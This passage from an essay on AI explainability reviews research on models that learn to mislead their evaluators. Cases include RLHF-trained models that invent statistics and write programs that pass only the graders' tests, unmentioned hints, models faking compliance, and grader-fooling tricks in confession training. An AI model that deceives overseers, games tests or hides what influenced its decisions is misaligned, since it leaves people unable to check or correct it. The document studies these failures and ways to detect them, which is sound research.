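- One person could operate the vault and try to fool the others, then supply the correct answers. This would catch a reporter that imitated an ordinary observer, but not one that imitated a very careful observer who checked for every trick a person might devise.
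- AI assistants could help people learn more about the world and so answer harder questions. But training might teach the predictor facts that would cost people much more to discover, even with help, and a reporter could imitate the best-informed person and still miss them.
- People could adopt the most accurate model of the world that training can find. But that model might contain nothing that corresponds to "diamond", which would leave them unable to answer the question.

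Extra data of this kind improves the judge that the reporter has to imitate, but the labels still reflect what the judge could work out, so a reporter that imitates the judge well enough will match them all. Likewise, if the bank tested 90 refusals instead of 60, the two versions of Gemma would tie at 90.

The Alignment Research Center, which published the original problem, then held a contest for solutions. *ELK prize results* reports 197 proposals and $274,000 in prizes. Many entrants looked for another difference between the two reporters. For example, the direct translator gives different answers when the facts differ but the video doesn't, so a developer might reward reporters whose answers vary more. A bad reporter could earn that reward by varying its answers at random. Another idea was to limit how much of the predictor's internal state the reporter could read, but working out what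 a person would believe sometimes takes less information than working out the truth.

These failures are less discouraging than they look, because the contest used a very strict standard. A proposal failed if anyone could describe a possible system that would defeat it, however unlikely. Christiano and colleagues thought it plausible that a reporter trained only on easy questions would learn to translate directly, since the predictor already understands the scene, but they wanted a method that was certain to work.

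Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, proved that a large class of methods cannot offer that certainty. One of their examples is an AI trained to judge whether code is correct, using an engineer's labels. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict correctness or to predict what the engineer would say, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to find. They prove two results, both for systems that do as well as possible at the task they are trained on:

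- If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, the system will end up giving the evaluator's answers instead of honest ones.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, the system may still learn to give the evaluator's answers.

The second result is that this may happen, with no estimate of how often. It applies only to training methods that don't favour one system over another when both perform equally well, so it may not apply to a method that examines a system's internals or happens to favour direct translation.

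Friedl and colleagues also separate honesty, which means reporting what one believes most likely, from truthfulness, which means being right. Experiments on models' self-reports suggest that models have incomplete information about their own decisions, so Gemma could honestly report a mistaken account of why it refused Li Wei, rather like a person who confabulates. It could also have the correct account but give the bank a more acceptable one. Solving the problem of the vault would prevent only this second kind of false explanation.

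### What happened when people's approval was the goal

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) measured the effects of this kind of training on two models with about 7 billion weights each. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote computer programs. The researchers trained the first model in two ways, once on ratings of similar arguments and once on general preferences collected from chatbot users. They found that people usually checked code with a few simple tests, so they rewarded the second model for any program that passed the two simplest tests available.

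They then paid 35 experienced readers to judge the answers and 10 students who could program to judge the programs, with a bonus for judging correctly. The readers had three minutes for each answer, and the students had ten minutes for each program.

| Task and training signal | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong answers accepted before training (%) | Wrong answers accepted after training (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
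| Passages, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Passages, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 14.3 | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training barely improved the models' accuracy, but it made people much worse at spotting their mistakes. Before training, the passage model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which made its mistakes easier to spot. Afterwards, its arguments were more consistent and the evidence it invented sounded more authoritative. One reader accepted an answer because the "statement and statistics" supported it, but the model had made up the statistics. The programs became harder to read but passed the tests the students wrote. In one case, the trained model's program passed 26.8 per cent of the full set of tests, against 58.3 per cent for the program from before training, but still passed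 every test the students wrote.

Wen and colleagues also trained models on whether the answers were actually correct. Those models became more accurate and misled people far less often when their answers were wrong. This is good evidence that the ratings, not the training procedure, caused the problem. But the models are small and old, and their arguments defended answers about a passage. The arguments were not presented as accounts of how the model had reached its decision.

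*Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) comes closer to that question. It put the solution to a problem in a model's prompt, though the model was not supposed to use it, and compared the model's results with and without the solution. The model did better with the solution but seldom mentioned it in its chain of thought. Using a reward model to choose answers widened this gap. A reward model that reads only the finished text cannot detect the solution's influence on it, just as the raters could not know about the grammar in the 40 untested refusals.

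*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar trade-off between approval and candour. After RLHF, more than 80 per cent of a model's responses earned the top satisfaction score, a 48 per cent increase. In tests about selling products, all four kinds of misleading language that the researchers measured became more common. These were empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering (misleading people with true statements). On political questions, the increases ranged from about 4 to 10 per cent.

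Developers of commercial models describe the same pressure. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) reports that the company's research found models can become too agreeable when training gives people's preferences too much weight, and that some training data reward a confident guess more than an admission of uncertainty.

But training on preferences may not increase every kind of dishonesty. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (2025) studied "faking", in which a model appears to comply with a harmful request but gives a deliberately useless answer. Across six public checkpoints from two model families, the versions trained on preferences faked slightly less than those trained on example answers, though the difference could easily be chance. Six checkpoints are too few to detect a small effect, and raters have little reason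 to reward this kind of faking.

People find it hardest to check an explanation when the causes are hidden, and models also seem to give worse explanations in those cases. In *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success*, Chacón Sartori (2026) asked language models to improve software in two settings. When they optimised how a compiler turns code into a working program, where the causes are difficult to observe, their actions succeeded 31 percentage points more often than their explanations. When they tuned the settings of a learning system, where the causes are easier to see, their explanations succeeded 30 points more often than their actions. The explanations sounded equally coherent in both settings. The study covers only these two settings, and it tested explanations of why a technique worked, not of why the model chose it. It also doesn't show that training on ratings caused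 the errors.

### Whether the demand for explanations is to blame

Mommaerts warns that demanding explainability will produce systems that merely imitate it. A demand can have this effect, since a model that nobody asks for reasons has no occasion to learn convincing ones. But the harm comes from rewarding people's approval when they can't tell whether what they approve of is true. In the programming experiment by Wen and colleagues, nobody asked the model to explain anything, and it still learned to write programs that fooled their readers. When the researchers rewarded correct programs and answers instead of approval, the models became more reliable.

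A company that must explain itself to a regulator is in a similar position. Suppose it costs a bank $5 to test whether the explanation in a refusal letter is accurate, and one in 20 untested explanations is false. The regulator tests a share *a* of the letters and fines the bank $1,000 for each false one it finds. If the bank sends a letter without testing it, the expected fine is

$1,000 × 0.05 × *a* = $50*a*

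When *a* is below 10 per cent, this is less than the $5 the bank saves. If the regulator only reads the letters, it will find almost no false explanations, and the cheapest way to comply is to write letters that sound right. A law can therefore require accurate reasons, as American credit law and the European court both do, and still lead only to superficial compliance.

In this example, the regulator could change the bank's behaviour by testing more letters or raising the fine. If it tested only 1 per cent of them, a fine of more than $10,000 would be enough. Dropping the requirement would remove the fine and give the bank even less reason to test. Real banks also worry about their reputations and lawsuits, so they may test more than this calculation suggests. But how well a requirement for explanations works still depends on how well the explanations are checked.

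Mommaerts also fears that the demand will favour shallow systems. How much that matters depends on how much accuracy people lose by choosing a system they can understand, which varies by task. Rudin found no loss in the case of COMPAS, while the pneumonia researchers accepted some. For conversation, nobody has an understandable system of comparable ability.

An opaque system that makes fewer errors than a readable one may still leave more of them uncorrected. Suppose that, among 10,000 loan applications, an opaque model wrongly refuses 100 people and a readable formula wrongly refuses 110. Everyone refused by the formula can see how it reached its result, and 15 of them find a mistake in their file and get the decision reversed. Only two people do so with the opaque model, because its explanations often point to the wrong part of the file. The formula then leaves 95 people wrongly refused,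 and the opaque model 98. With different numbers the opaque model would do better, so a lender would have to count corrections as well as errors before claiming that a readable formula sacrifices too much accuracy.

Rudin's proposal to build understandable models from the start also removes the incentive to produce convincing falsehoods. The formula is itself the explanation, so there is no separate explanation for people's approval to shape. Chacón Sartori objects that advocates of interpretable models, including Rudin, treat a coherent explanation as a sign that a system is reliable. This is a good objection to trusting fluent text, but it is weaker against a formula because the bank uses the same calculation it publishes, though that calculation can still be a bad one.

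Li Wei's bank could combine the two approaches by letting a formula make the decision and using Gemma only to read documents. An applicant's grammar might still affect the decision through what Gemma passes to the formula. If Gemma rated an applicant's account of a missed payment as less credible because of the spelling, the formula would use that biased rating. But the bank would know which rating to investigate, which is easier than searching the whole decision for bias.

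### Training on answers that someone has checked

When developers know the right answer, they can reward a model for giving it instead of for being convincing. Li et al. (2026) used this idea in *Spilling the Beans* to train models to admit mistakes. The researchers put each of 385 school-level questions into two short conversations, one with a correct answer and one with a false answer. The user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model learned to reply honestly in both.

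The researchers then questioned models that had hidden objectives. The F1 score, which is 1 when an interrogation finds every hidden objective and raises no false alarms, was 0.98 for the trained models and 0 for a comparison model, which lied under the same questioning. The trained models revealed between 28 and 100 per cent of the details of their objectives, and the comparison model revealed none. The result is striking because the training used only simple factual questions that had nothing to do with hidden objectives.

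However, Chaurasia, Tan and Li point out in *Off policy honesty training generalizes better than on* that the method trains a model to give false answers half the time so that it has something to admit. They applied it to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and then asked new factual questions that the original model could answer. The trained model got 48 per cent of them wrong. To avoid this, they used mistakes that GPT-4.1 really makes, and the error rate fell to 11 per cent, close to that of the untrained model.

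But after the gentler training, honesty spread much less to new situations. The researchers instructed each version of the model to defend a wrong answer and conceal the mistake, then asked it whether the answer was true. They subtracted how often it "confessed" to right answers from how often it confessed to wrong ones. The difference was 48 points after the damaging version of the training and 5 after the gentler one, which was no better than with no training. They could not find out why. One idea was that the model believed its own mistakes, but choosing mistakes it believed weakly instead of strongly made almost no difference. They tested only one model and mostly trained each version once.

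At present, the method seems better suited to auditing a copy of a model than to improving the model a bank uses. It also needs known answers, and the reason for a refusal is much harder to find than the right answer to a school question. Researchers can create known reasons by planting preferences in a model, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and a bank could use the results of its own tests. But the training can't correct the model's explanations of influences that nobody planted or tested.

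*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes to go beyond what evaluators can check. It trains a model under evaluators of varying quality and includes that quality in the input, in the hope that the model will later answer as it would for an ideal evaluator. But even the best evaluator in training has limits, so in the vault example the model might learn to imagine a cleverer person watching the same video, and a good enough trick would still fool that person.

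### Confessions

In December 2025 OpenAI described a way to reward a model for admitting what it did wrong. After giving its main answer, the model writes a separate report, which OpenAI calls a confession, that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any doubts. A second model scores the confession only for honesty, and the confession doesn't affect the reward for the main answer. A model that cheated on a test can therefore keep the reward for cheating and earn another for admitting it.

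OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to elicit misbehaviour. On average, it broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4 per cent of cases. That is a share of all cases, including those in which the model did nothing wrong, so if it misbehaved half the time, it would have failed to confess to roughly 9 per cent of its misbehaviour.

One of OpenAI's examples is a request for a letter whose sentences alternate between 12 and 18 words. The model did not count properly and wrote "(12)" or "(18)" after its sentences, which could fool a careless grader. In its confession, it reported that it had not met the requirement. OpenAI then deliberately used a grader that was bad at counting for both the answers and the confessions. During training, the model got better at fooling the grader with its answers, but its confessions became more accurate,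 until it reported nearly all its failures.

*Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains how training can favour deception by comparing the chances of success. Suppose a model has a 10 per cent chance of solving a hard programming problem and a 50 per cent chance of fooling the grader with a trick. The trick earns more reward on average, so training favours it. When the model has to report what it did, denying the trick might also work half the time. But an honest confession can show exactly how the trick worked, which is easy for a grader to check. If the grader accepts such confessions 90 per cent of the time, honesty earns more than denial. The same is true whenever an honest confession is more likely to be accepted than a false one.

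That condition may not hold in Li Wei's case. If Gemma reported that her grammar had changed the decision, the grader could not confirm this from the application. If it reported that her score of 584 was too low, the grader could look up the score. If the grader accepted the report about grammar 40 per cent of the time and the report about the score 90 per cent of the time, training would reward the false report more often. Confessions should therefore work best for broken rules that leave visible evidence, and worst for hidden influences on a judgement.

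Barak and colleagues gave a monitoring model either the confession or the chain of thought. On tests of whether a hint or a bias had influenced an answer, the monitor often did worse with the confession than with the chain of thought. The researchers say these tests suit confessions badly because being influenced by a hint isn't really wrongdoing, but they are the tests that matter to an applicant who wants to know what influenced a decision. Barak and colleagues also warn that a model might answer honestly about what its confession covers but not reveal problems that nobody thought to ask about.

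OpenAI says almost all the missed confessions came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed, rather than an attempt to mislead. This is reassuring about GPT-5 Thinking, but it leaves unclear what the training improved. If the model was hiding little to begin with, it may have become more thorough instead of more honest. Testing the method on a model that lies in its confessions before training would help settle this. OpenAI calls the method a proof of concept and points out that confessions reveal bad behaviour without preventing it.

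### Comparing explanations with other evidence

A developer could also compare a model's explanations with its internal workings. Wen and colleagues tried a simple version using a probe, a small program trained to recognise a pattern in a model's internal numbers. Similar probes had scored 99.3 per cent, on a scale where guessing scores 50, at catching a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to write flawed programs. Wen and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on models that had learned through RLHF to mislead people, even after they tried to improve it. A tool that detects deliberately trained deception may therefore miss deception that training produces unintentionally.

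*Truthful or Fabricated?* proposes using causal attribution, which estimates how much each part of the input affected the answer. This could reveal that a model relied on a solution it never mentioned in its reasoning. But if developers use the estimate in training, the model might learn to give explanations that match the estimate even where the estimate is wrong. This is why Amodei wants developers to keep some of their inspections out of training.

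The bank can do the simplest comparison without looking inside Gemma. It could collect the explanations for the 40 untested refusals, then pick some at random and rerun those applications with details changed. Four of the convincing version's 40 explanations were false. If the bank tests ten refusals, it has a 70 per cent chance of finding at least one of the four, and if it tests 20, the chance is about 95 per cent. Because the bank chooses which refusals to test after collecting the explanations, the convincing version can't give accurate explanations only for the ones that will be tested.

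If these tests also counted towards the model's training, they would reward the faithful version wherever the two versions got different results. But the results would differ only if the bank changed the right details. If it varied the applicants' income, debts and credit scores but not their English, a higher score might well turn all four refusals into approvals, and the convincing version's explanations would pass.
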